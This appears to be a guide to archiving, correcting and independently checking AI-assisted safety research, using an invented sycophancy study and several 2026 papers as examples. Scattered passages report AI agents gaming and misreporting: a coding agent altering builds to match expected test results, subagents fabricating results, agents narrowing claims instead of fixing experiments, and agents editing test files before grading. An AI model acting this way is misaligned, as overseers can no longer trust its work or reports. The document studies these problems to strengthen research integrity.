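Records on Zenodo, a free research archive run by CERN, the European physics laboratory, become harder to change after the first month. According to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025), owners can freely modify or delete their files for 30 days after publication. Later deletions need a justification, which Zenodo's staff review, and a "tombstone" page remains so that citation links still work. Owners can edit the title, the author list and other descriptive details at any time, according to Zenodo's help page *Can I edit records after they have been published?* Claims and corrections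 are therefore better placed in the deposited files than in the description alone.

Zenodo gives each version of a deposit its own DOI, a permanent identifier for citations, and gives all the versions together another DOI (OpenAIRE, *Zenodo now supports DOI versioning!*). A paper that reports a number should cite the DOI of the version that produced it. Zenodo also holds the listed authors responsible for everything in a deposit, including AI-generated files (*What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*).

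Other archives have different rules. At CERN's institutional repository, authors must create a new version to change any file and cannot delete a published record themselves, according to CERN's *Published records*. Figshare, a commercial archive, lets authors edit public items and creates a new version for only some kinds of change, according to its *How to edit or delete your item*.

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, copies public repositories with their history. If an author later rewrites a repository's history, the archive still has the version it copied. Authors who want to publish only hashes can use a public log such as Rekor, which the Sigstore project runs for signed software.

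| Place | What it preserves | Who can still change or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Git repository on a site such as GitHub | Every commit, linked by hash | The owner can rewrite the history or delete the repository |
| Zenodo | Each published version, with its own DOI | The owner can change or delete files for 30 days; afterwards, staff decide on deletions |
| OSF project | The current files and their earlier versions | The owner can delete files |
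| OSF registration | A dated copy that the owner cannot edit; updates appear as new versions | The owner can withdraw it, which removes the contents but leaves the title, names and dates |
| Software Heritage | Public code and its history, as found at each visit | The author cannot delete it, but the archive can act on legal requests; changes between visits may be lost |
| Public transparency log | The hash of a file and proof that the log contains it | The operator cannot remove an entry unnoticed if others hold an earlier root; nobody can recover a lost file from its hash |

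A small team can do its daily work in git, deposit each release on Zenodo or as an OSF registration, and print the hash of the deposited archive in the paper. Readers can use the hash to detect whether a file was swapped during its first 30 days on Zenodo, when replacement is still possible.

### A frozen study with its correction beside it

In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, which is itself about record-keeping, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept records that could be added to but not altered. If an AI tool rewords a claim after somebody has approved it, the approval, evidence and analysis may all be genuine, but they apply to the earlier wording, so the new claim looks better supported than it is.

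Their protocol, PAC-2026, ties permission to publish to one exact version, which it identifies by hash. Before publication, separate checks cover:

- the evidence for each claim
- the runs and files that the claim depends on
- what the authors measured and what they did not
- a person's approval of this exact version
- whether the page that readers see matches the approved record
- the history of the claim, including any challenges and corrections.

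Each check ends in a pass, a failure or "cannot verify", and a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. If all six pass, the authors receive a single-use permit. Changing the text's meaning requires a new approval and a new permit. After publication, authors add challenges, corrections and withdrawals as new events linked to the earlier ones.

Authors can pass the third check without measuring something, as long as they explicitly record that they did not measure it. The invented study could therefore be published without a hand-check of the earlier labels, but its authors could not leave the field for it blank.

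Tiltack and colleagues tested the rules with a model checker, a program that visits every situation a small model of the rules can reach. It explored 110,764 states in ten models and found no violation. They also deliberately broke the rules in 76 ways, and each time the checker produced the violation or blind spot they expected. These results cover only the small models. Six of the ten models came unchanged from an earlier version of the protocol and do not test its newest rules about time.

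The protocol's previous version accepted an approval whose digital proof was older than the human decision it was meant to confirm. The new version rejects that approval. Tiltack and colleagues left the old version unchanged, so readers can see both the fault and the fix.

They also built an alternative from existing software tools and tested it on three sets of selected cases. It handled 13 of the 21 cases correctly before the repair aimed at each set, and all 21 afterwards. A team could therefore get these protections without adopting PAC-2026.

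#### Test values from a public random number

To show that they had not picked convenient test values, Tiltack and colleagues ran a further test using drand, a public service that publishes a new, unpredictable random number at regular intervals. On 12 September 2026, they froze the programs, the expected results and the analysis, and had four timestamping services date the files. The last timestamp came 316 seconds before the chosen random number appeared. That number determined the values in 240 test cases, so nobody could have known them when the files were frozen.

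Two programs that create records and two that check them ran in all four combinations. All 183 scored cases matched the expected results. The researchers excluded the other 57 from scoring because they had withdrawn those types of case or found the rules ambiguous.

The random number determined only the values, and the researchers already knew the types of case and the expected results. An AI coding agent had also changed all three software builds under test, partly to make them match the known results. The trial runs before the freeze first produced nine discrepancies in 192 scored cases. Withdrawing three types of case removed all nine discrepancies and left 183 cases with none. The researchers say they withdrew these types after a review that did not consider the outcomes. Readers can question that decision because both counts are in the published record.

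The invented study could use the same method for its hand-check. If its authors published the hash of the label file and then used a public random number to choose the 60 answers, nobody could suspect them of picking easy ones.

#### The separate correction

In one of the ambiguous cases, a record listed a measurement as existing but gave a hash that matched neither the expected value nor any supplied file. All four combinations of programs accepted the record, and the rules did not make clear whether they should have.

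Tiltack and colleagues left the frozen study on Zenodo as version 0.1.0 and published a proposed correction as version 0.2.0. The correction specifies what a measurement record must refer to, and it passed 49 new test cases. The researchers did not use it to rescore the original study. The paper's supplement prints the hash of the version 0.1.0 archive, so readers can check that the file has not changed.

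Three of their older deposits were once public but are now restricted. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the files from the experiment those deposits document, even if the archive has preserved them intact.

The protocol is still at an early stage. Nobody has built an independent version from the specification alone, and no newsroom or journal has tested whether it reduces errors. Tiltack coordinates projects that use the wider system that the protocol is part of, and expects to join a company that implements that system. The protocol has 36 data formats and 53 result codes, which is more than most two-author papers need. Two authors could adopt its most useful idea with little effort by each approving the hash of the final PDF, and approving again if the file changes.

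### Old labels kept next to new ones

Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found a serious fault in their own earlier security experiment. The program that labelled an agent's behaviour as an attack had used information about which version of the test the agent received, so identical behaviour could get different labels.

Ahmed and Abbas could relabel everything because they had kept the raw outputs, the log of tool calls and hashes for each attempt. They left the old labels unchanged, wrote new rules, recorded the hash of those rules before counting the new results by condition, and published both sets of labels side by side. Of the 70 requests that the old program had labelled as successful attacks or attempted hijackings, 58 were ordinary, authorised work. If they had overwritten the old file, readers would have seen a reasonable set of labels and no sign of how wrong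 the first set had been.

Two reviewers then checked 96 of the new classifications. They agreed with each other every time but disagreed with the new rules in four cases. Ahmed and Abbas left the rules and their result unchanged and described the four disagreements, so readers can decide which view is right.

The public part of the record is less complete, because the linked repository holds a snapshot from before the correction and the reviewers' records are private. A reader can follow the correction in the paper but cannot reproduce it from that snapshot.

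### Correcting the invented study

In the invented study, the researchers posted their paper and files on 18 May. Three weeks later, a reader noticed a judge reply that began "Not sycophantic at first sight" but ended with the verdict "sycophantic". The script had recorded the first label instead of the verdict. The researchers found 36 such replies, all to answers given after the training. Their hand-check of 60 answers had about a one-in-six chance of missing a fault of this size.

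Because only 23 days have passed, Zenodo would still let the authors replace the label file without creating a new version. They publish a second version instead and add this entry to the record:

> Entry 5, 10 June. Correction to entry 4. Hash of the previous entry: e2d8. We reported that 252 of 1,200 answers (21%) were sycophantic after the training. The correct figure is 288 (24%), so the fall is 120 answers (10 percentage points), not 156 (13 points). Our script read the first label in each judge reply, but in 36 replies the judge changed its verdict and the last label was the right one. The coding agent wrote the script. Author A read it and missed the fault, and none of our 20 test replies contained two labels. A reader reported the first case on 8 June. We searched all 2,400 replies and found none beyond these 36. The pre-training figure of 408 is unchanged, but we still have not checked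 those labels by hand. We have added a repaired script, a new label file, three more test replies, and a list of the 36 answers with their old and new labels. All files from version 1 remain available. Author B is responsible for the corrected figures.

The sampling error is still about 1.8 points, so a 95% interval for the fall runs from roughly 6 to 14 points. The interval excludes zero and the fall is above 5 points, so the result still meets the criterion in the frozen protocol. The effect is smaller, but the authors can still conclude that the training reduced sycophancy on these prompts.

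They post a new version of the paper with 24% in the abstract, the results and every chart that used the old number, and put a dated note on the first page. The earlier version stays online. They also add a note to the Zenodo description of version 1, since a reader who follows an old citation may not look for a newer version.

The claim table changes in two rows, and the old wording stays in it:

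| Version 1 | Version 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers fell from 408 to 252 out of 1,200 | Sycophantic answers fell from 408 to 288 out of 1,200 | The script misread 36 judge replies |
| Finch 1 mislabels at most 4.9% of the answers from after the training | At most 4.9% of the corrected labels from after the training are wrong | The hand-check tested the judge and the script together, so the old wording described it badly |

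The 4.9% limit still holds because the correction did not change any of the 60 labels in the sample. The claims about the training code and the earlier paper also stay the same, because neither depends on the script.

The old label file and the faulty script also stay where they were, with a note that points to the correction. Anyone who counted 252 in May can rerun the old script to see where the number came from. Another team that copied the script can check its own work for the same fault.

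### False entries and missing runs

An append-only record preserves false entries as well as true ones. Ahmed and Abbas's original experiment had frozen code, hashes and a full set of tests, but anyone who repeated it would have reproduced exactly the same wrong labels. In the invented study, the hashes matched for all three weeks that the published result was wrong.

The record also cannot show runs that nobody entered. If the agent had trained ten models and logged only the best, the chain would still be intact. Authors can reduce this risk by having the software that starts each run write the entry before the run begins, and by not giving the agent permission to delete it. If they rent a model over the internet, the record can also be compared with the provider's bill. One full run of the invented study needs 2,400 judge replies plus a few retries, so the authors would need to explain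 a bill for 24,000.

A reader can also receive a genuine record that is missing its latest entries. Tiltack and colleagues point out that an unbroken history ending in "published" may omit a later challenge that somebody has withheld. It is safest to get the latest version from the archive rather than rely on a copy from the authors.

### Committing to files that must stay private

An agent's transcript may contain passwords, personal data or, in some safety studies, working attacks. Removing such material from a public record that nobody can alter may be impossible. Authors should therefore search transcripts for it before publishing them and change any password that has appeared in one, even if they delete the file.

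Researchers who withhold a transcript can still commit to its contents by publishing its hash. Suppose a research team publishes the hash of its full transcripts in May, and a reviewer with permission to see them asks for a copy in September. If the copy's hash matches the published one, the team has not removed an embarrassing session since May.

If the file is short or predictable, the authors should add a salt before hashing, as Ding and Feng did with SlowLab's random seeds, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the hash. The authors keep the salt secret and give it to the reviewer with the file.

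Readers cannot use a single hash to verify a transcript with passages removed, because removing them changes the hash. Authors can instead hash each message with its own salt, build a Merkle tree from the hashes and publish its root. Later, they release the harmless messages with their salts, and only the hashes of the others. Readers can then recompute the root to check that the released messages are unchanged, and can see how many messages are missing and where. But they cannot tell whether the authors had a good reason to withhold those messages.

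A published hash also does not oblige anyone to produce the file, and the authors may lose it or refuse to show it. Tiltack and colleagues add that the hash alone does not prove that the contents are true or that the file existed on the date its authors claim. A dated deposit addresses the question of timing, and depositing the file itself under restricted access also guards against its loss. According to *About Zenodo*, Zenodo offers restricted access and lets authors share protected links with reviewers.

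## Checking the work from outside

The public record of the invented study shows what its authors claimed and what they corrected. Whether the corrected result is right is something other people have to test. They can recompute it from the saved outputs (reanalysis), run the authors' code again (re-execution), or test the claim with new code or data (independent replication). Each check reveals some faults and misses others:

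| Possible fault in the invented study | Reanalysis | Re-execution | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors copied a total wrongly | Reveals it | Reveals it only if the error is larger than chance variation | Rarely reveals it |
| The script misreads the judge's labels | Reveals it if the checker writes a new script | Repeats it | Avoids it, so the results may differ |
| The agent made up some of the outputs | Usually misses it | Usually reveals it | May reveal it |
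| The authors kept the best of several training runs | Misses it | May reveal it if the checker uses new random seeds | May reveal it |
| The training code differs from the method in the paper | Misses it | Repeats it | May reveal it |
| The judge overlooks flattery | Misses it unless somebody relabels the answers | Repeats it | Reveals it if the new judge is better |
| The prompts cover too few situations | Misses it | Repeats it | Reveals it if the prompts are new and broader |

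### Reanalysis

Reanalysis needs no access to the model and may take less than an hour, so it should usually come first. In the invented study, a reviewer downloads the 1,200 replies the judge gave after the training and writes a short script to count the final verdicts. The count is 288 (24%), as in the corrected paper. The original script would have given 252 and seemed to confirm an error. It is therefore best to recount the main result from the rawest files.

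*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) studies whether an evaluator could detect faults planted in a simulated decision-making system, and it comes with a package that makes reanalysis easy. The program verify.py checks the released files against a manifest, then recomputes 56 validation checks, the error limits, the statistical models and the final verdicts. It uses the saved rows of data instead of the saved summaries, so it would expose a summary that contradicted the data.

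Running verify.py is still a weaker check than writing a new program. Zhu and Chang call their validation independent, but it came from the same project. Because verify.py starts from saved rows, it also can't establish that the simulator produced them. A sceptical reader could test that by running the simulator, which took the authors about three hours on one computer.

Reanalysis can also confirm a number that people misinterpret. Zhu and Chang's alarm was meant to sound when demand moved away from a reference level. It sounded in 29 of 45 tests without a planted fault. All 29 were among the 30 tests in which demand had shifted, and the alarm never sounded in the 15 tests at the reference level. A reader could still mistake 29 out of 45 for a false-alarm rate of 64%. Recomputing the total would not reveal that mistake, so the reader also has to check what the total measures.

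To prevent such mistakes, Zhu and Chang list the conclusion that each type of result does *not* support. For example, they found no false detections in 20 components of the system, but they report an upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate rather than claiming it is zero.

### Re-execution

Suppose an outside team runs the corrected code of the invented study from the beginning. It trains Alder 2 again and sends it the same 1,200 prompts. This time, Finch 1 labels 300 answers (25%) as sycophantic instead of 288 (24%).

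Chance alone can easily explain the difference. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and repeating a training run may not give exactly the same model. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the sampling error on the difference is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 1,200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 1,200) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

Two runs of an identical method would differ by a point or more over half of the time.

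Both runs used the same prompts, so the team can also compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose 100 labels changed in the second run, 56 to sycophantic and 44 to non-sycophantic. If each change was equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the net change is √100, or 10, and a net change of 12 or more in either direction would happen about a quarter of the time. But if only 12 labels had changed, all to sycophantic, chance would be a poor explanation, and the team should look for something those prompts have in common.

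With 408 sycophantic answers before the training, the fall would now be 9 points instead of 10. This supports the claim that the code produces such a fall. Because the outside team reused the code and Finch 1, it doesn't show that the code carries out the method in the paper or that Finch 1 recognises flattery.

### What changed when researchers reran an archive

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* reports an unusually thorough check of this kind on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses test results to choose which versions to develop further. The system's developers had released an archive of 245 versions and 6,006 test verdicts. The researchers reran the tests that decide whether each saved code change solves its task, but they did not rerun the agents, so the check falls between reanalysis and re-execution.

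They reran 1,929 of the evaluations six times each, three times with normal processing power and three times with one sixteenth of it. Before starting, they registered two decisions that might change: which version was best, and how the full system ranked against two reduced versions.

Neither decision changed. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so reversing their order would have required at least 13 changed verdicts. Altering the ranking of the systems would have required at least seven. The researchers knew these margins in advance, and their result is weak evidence about closer comparisons. They also could not test the choices the system had made along the way.

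In 23 evaluations, all six reruns disagreed with the archive. Seven disagreements followed a revision to the list of required tests, and nine involved tests that needed the internet, which the reruns blocked. The other seven all concerned one task. The researchers could not explain them, but they disappeared when the researchers repeated the work on a second machine. Rebuilding the software environments changed 16 verdicts. A few differences like these are normal in an honest re-execution, so a perfect match is too strict a standard.

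A checker who gets a different result should also examine their own setup. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, discards an agent's changes to test files before grading its work. Someone who applied the saved changes without this step would have graded different code. The researchers noticed this by comparing file sizes and checksums with those in the archive.

#### A result of zero that left the question open

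The same paper includes a study of SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks for testing agents. The benchmark's grading program can block internet access, and the researchers tested whether this would cause previously accepted solutions to fail. They tested 281 such solutions, and none was rejected.

For 222 of those solutions, however, the settings with and without the internet were identical, so testing them could not have revealed a problem. Only 59 solutions, all in the programming language Go, could have revealed one. None of the 59 was rejected, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rejection rate at 4.95% if the solutions are independent, close to the limit from the hand-check of 60 labels. The researchers had asked whether the rate reached 3%, and ruling that out would have taken 99 such solutions. A follow-up was inconclusive because a reference solution, which should always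 pass, failed once.

The researchers report this limit plainly. Reporting only "no failures in 281 cases" would have been true but misleading. Their AI-use statement is less informative. They disclose using AI assistants for writing, coding, literature search and internal review, but do not name the assistants or specify which code the assistants wrote.

### When the model has changed or disappeared

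It may be impossible to re-run a study that used a commercial model, because the developer may have retired it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of cases, the developer had already retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. Where there was a retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Safety researchers may have different habits, but they often use the same models.

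Withdrawn models are only one obstacle to reproducing a study. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started with 69 articles that had used OpenAI's services and reproduced two, both only partly. Most of the obstacles were the same as in other software research, and withdrawn models were the only one specific to language models.

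A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) distinguishes a moving alias such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can point to a newer model, from a dated version such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT models the same prediction task over 18 months, and the size of the errors shifted sharply in one day when OpenAI changed the model behind the service.

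Researchers can still check much of a study if its raw outputs survive. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt and measured how consistently each gave the same list. Within ten weeks, four of the eight were no longer available through the service he had used. He then examined seven of his own claims and assumptions without collecting new measurements, and only one remained strongly supported.

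When Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts, the model that claim identified as least consistent stayed last 99% of the time, but the top model kept its place only 68% of the time. Combining the repeated measurements in another reasonable way changed four of the eight results. Such problems can occur even when a study's models are still available, and a reviewer with the saved outputs could find them.

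Other doubts can be resolved only by running the model again. Sarkar had treated a DeepSeek model as inaccessible because all 27 logged attempts had failed. He later suspected that the time limit in his own program had caused the failures, but he could no longer check because the service had retired the model.

If Finch 1, the judge in the invented study, is no longer available, outsiders can still recount its labels, read the 2,400 answers and label a sample by hand. If they train Alder 2 again, they will need a new judge for the new answers, and a different result could come from either the answers or the judge. They can separate the two effects by having the new judge label the old answers too. If it labels 26% of the old answers and 27% of the new ones as sycophantic, compared with the original 24%, the change of judge accounts for two points of the three-point difference and the change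 in answers accounts for one.

Open-weight models avoid much of this problem because a checker can keep a copy. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that such a version is fixed, whereas research on a closed model can't be replicated once the model is gone. But a safety finding about an open model may not apply to the commercial models that most people use. When a study is about a commercial model, its authors can add an open one for comparison, as *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends. Later researchers can then rerun the tests on the open model, although this won't preserve the original result.

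### Independent replication

A replication of the invented study would start from the claim that the training reduces sycophancy. Another group would write its own training code from the paper's description, collect new prompts and use a different judge, preferably one it had checked by hand. If sycophancy fell again, a mistake in the original script or a quirk of Finch 1 would be unlikely to explain the result.

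The group also needs about 320 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 34% to 24%. If the true fall is only to 29%, it needs about 1,350. A small replication that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence against the original.

A failed replication, even a large one, has several possible explanations. The original result may be wrong, the effect may exist only for certain prompts, or the new group may have implemented the method differently. The two groups can narrow down the explanations by exchanging materials. If the new group's code reproduces the original result on the original prompts, the difference in prompts probably explains the failure.

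The replicators should also disclose which models they used, so that a reviewer can see whether both groups relied on the same coding agent.

Outside checks appear to be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, which he coded alone. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an attempt by outsiders to break its central claim. Navaie concludes that such checks cannot be common, but the 95% interval for the share of papers citing one runs from 0 to 27.8%, which allows for more than one in four. The method may also undercount checks, because a replication usually appears too late for the original paper to cite it. A larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders is under way.

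### Eight principles and a way to score them

Navaie proposes a code for safety research that covers more than replication. For each principle, a reviewer gives a paper 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if the paper meets the full requirement, choosing the lower score when in doubt. The last column below shows the average scores of eight well-known alignment papers, calculated from Navaie's published group averages.

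| Principle | What earns a 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough code and data for real scrutiny, or a documented reason for withholding them | 0.6 |
| Full reporting | Failures and null results, funding and conflicts of interest, and a way to publish corrections | 0 |
| Claims in proportion to evidence | Clear measures and baselines, and at least one test of robustness | 1.0 |
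| Independent verification | A replication, a structured attack by outsiders, or a package designed for one | 0.6 |
| Care of artifacts | Versions, a permanent identifier, the software environment, a licence and a named maintainer | 0.4 |
| Organised scepticism | Systematic attempts to break the result, with successes and failures reported | 0.5 |
| Accounting for uncertainty | A list of assumptions, unknowns and possible failures, and a statement of the remaining risk | 0 |
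| Relevance to decisions | What the result does and does not imply, and when people should rely on it | 1.0 |

A second coder scored three of the eight papers and agreed with the first on 83% of the 24 scores. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is encouraging but rests on very few papers. Nobody has yet tested whether papers with high scores are more likely to be right, and Navaie calls the code a proposal that still needs validation.

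The paper has some inconsistencies. The text describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every group, but the published table gives 0.75, 0, 1 and 1. The eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene" in the initial list, which is mainly about separating speculation from fact, but "decision relevance" in the scoring rules. Under the detailed scoring instructions, a paper can also earn full marks for independent verification by inviting replication with a clear protocol, even if nobody has accepted, so reviewers should ask whether an outsider has actually done the verification.

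The code's requirements increase with the stakes. For exploratory work, the main requirement is to label conjectures. Ordinary empirical claims need an analysis plan, full reporting and a replication package. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures also needs independent replication or adversarial testing by outsiders, and a claim used to justify deployment must meet all eight principles. The invented study is an ordinary empirical paper, but it would have to meet all eight if a company cited it to justify releasing a model.

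Authors could learn to follow these rules formally without serving their purpose. To discourage this, Navaie suggests random inspections of artifacts and a lottery that selects some important claims for outside verification. He also suggests that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent results. The reserved funding seems the most practical part of the proposal, because few researchers can spend months checking somebody else's work without pay.

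### Restricted access and open release

Some files are too dangerous or confidential to publish, so Navaie's code includes a four-level "disclosure ladder":

- **L0, public:** the authors release the code, the data where the law allows, the evaluation programs and the overall results.
- **L1, public with redactions:** they remove dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details and record why.
- **L2, controlled access:** they share sensitive files with vetted outsiders under agreed terms.
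- **L3, delayed release:** they announce what they are withholding and why, and publish it when the risk has fallen or protections exist.

Under the proposal, a committee decides what to withhold. Its members include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one external expert. For lower-stakes claims, a company may use its internal safety team instead of the external expert. The committee describes who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or limited access would help. It then chooses a level of disclosure and sets a date or condition for reconsidering it. The members' names and the basic decision are public, and outsiders can appeal to a committee with at least half new members.

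Open release is much better for finding unexpected faults. In the invented study, an ordinary reader noticed the first misread label. If the authors had shown the files only to two reviewers of their choice, perhaps neither would have opened the reply with that label. Restricted access also gives authors some control over who criticises them, and a reviewer who depends on a company for future access may hesitate to offend it.

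Publishing everything can cause irreversible harm. A working jailbreak remains usable even after the researchers who posted it take it down. Test answers can also leak into the training data of future models and invalidate the test.

Authors can often publish their evidence while withholding dangerous material. For a jailbreak study, they could release the judge's labels, the counts and the analysis code, and show the prompts only to vetted reviewers. Similarly, the package for *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* contains verdicts, identifiers and hashes but not the benchmark solutions. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and people with access to the withheld material can check whether the labels are right.

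Open release should be the default, and authors should have to justify each category of file they withhold. Making files "available on request" is not enough, because the authors can ignore the request. If a paper relies on restricted files for a claim about safety, at least one reviewer whom the authors did not choose should see those files. The reviewer should state publicly what they were allowed to inspect, what they tested and what they could not see.

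### Research that runs well but answers little

A study can have working code and matching numbers but still not be worth doing, or have a design that does not answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined this part of research through "shadow evaluations", in which they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors graded the result.

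They had several reasons for not relying on blind peer review. Conferences have more submissions than qualified reviewers, and NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI-written papers also cost little to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the one that gets in. By contrast, the original authors had spent months on the question, and the agent could not look up their answer.

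The two papers were NeurIPS submissions, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting changes in the data given to a tabular model. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional compute credits and full web access. It could also have AI tools review its drafts.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented data to make a result look better. Five times, a subagent made up or misreported results, but the main agent caught the error each time. The agents' first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas, and the agents produced a few minor findings that the authors considered relevant.

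Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their best ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned those ideas too soon. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When the AI reviews were negative, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They left more than half of the model budget unspent and exceeded the page limit.

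The AI reviews found many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints. A reviewer who uses such a tool should therefore treat its report as a list of things to look into and decide personally which ones matter. It is unknown whether the tools can tell good research from bad, because both papers were poor. AI reviewers may also mark a paper down for disclosing an agent's work.

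Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures, although this agent used up its model budget in about two days and found a more realistic dataset. Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in AI research, so restricted access affects outside evaluators as well as replicators.

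The agents supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers, and their many robustness checks were genuine. Neither made up for poor data and a conclusion that did not follow, and it took people who knew the subject to see which weaknesses were fatal.

### Questions for judging an AI-assisted safety paper

| | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the authors measure what they make claims about? | They tested one set of prompts but claim that the model is "safe" or "aligned" |
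| 2 | Could the test have found the problem? | They report no failures but not how many cases could have revealed one, or they count missing answers as safe |
| 3 | Do the raw outputs give the main result? | The repository contains only summaries, or the only way to get the number is to run the authors' script |
| 4 | What did AI do, and how did people check it? | "We reviewed all AI-generated content", with no test or sample |
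| 5 | Is the model under test related to the judge or the coding agent? | The paper does not name all the models |
| 6 | How many versions of the experiment did the authors try? | There is no plan with an outside date, or the paper omits planned analyses |
| 7 | Can anyone still run the same model? | The paper gives an alias without a version or date |
| 8 | Who outside the team has checked the claim? | The "independent" check was another program or model that the authors ran themselves |
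| 9 | What have the authors withheld, and who can see it? | "Available on request", with no reason, procedure or review date |
| 10 | Who answers for each main claim, and where do corrections appear? | Files have changed without a new version or an explanation |

A reader with ten minutes should check whether the main claim matches what the authors measured and whether the test could have failed. Both checks require only the paper, and a problem with either can make further checks pointless. A reader with an hour can also recalculate the main result from the raw outputs, read 20 of those outputs chosen at random, and then read the AI-use statement.

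A funder should ask about the plan, outside checks and access to files before awarding a grant, so that it can make them conditions. Anyone relying on the paper to decide whether to release a model needs answers to all ten questions, and should pay for an independent replication if nobody has done one.
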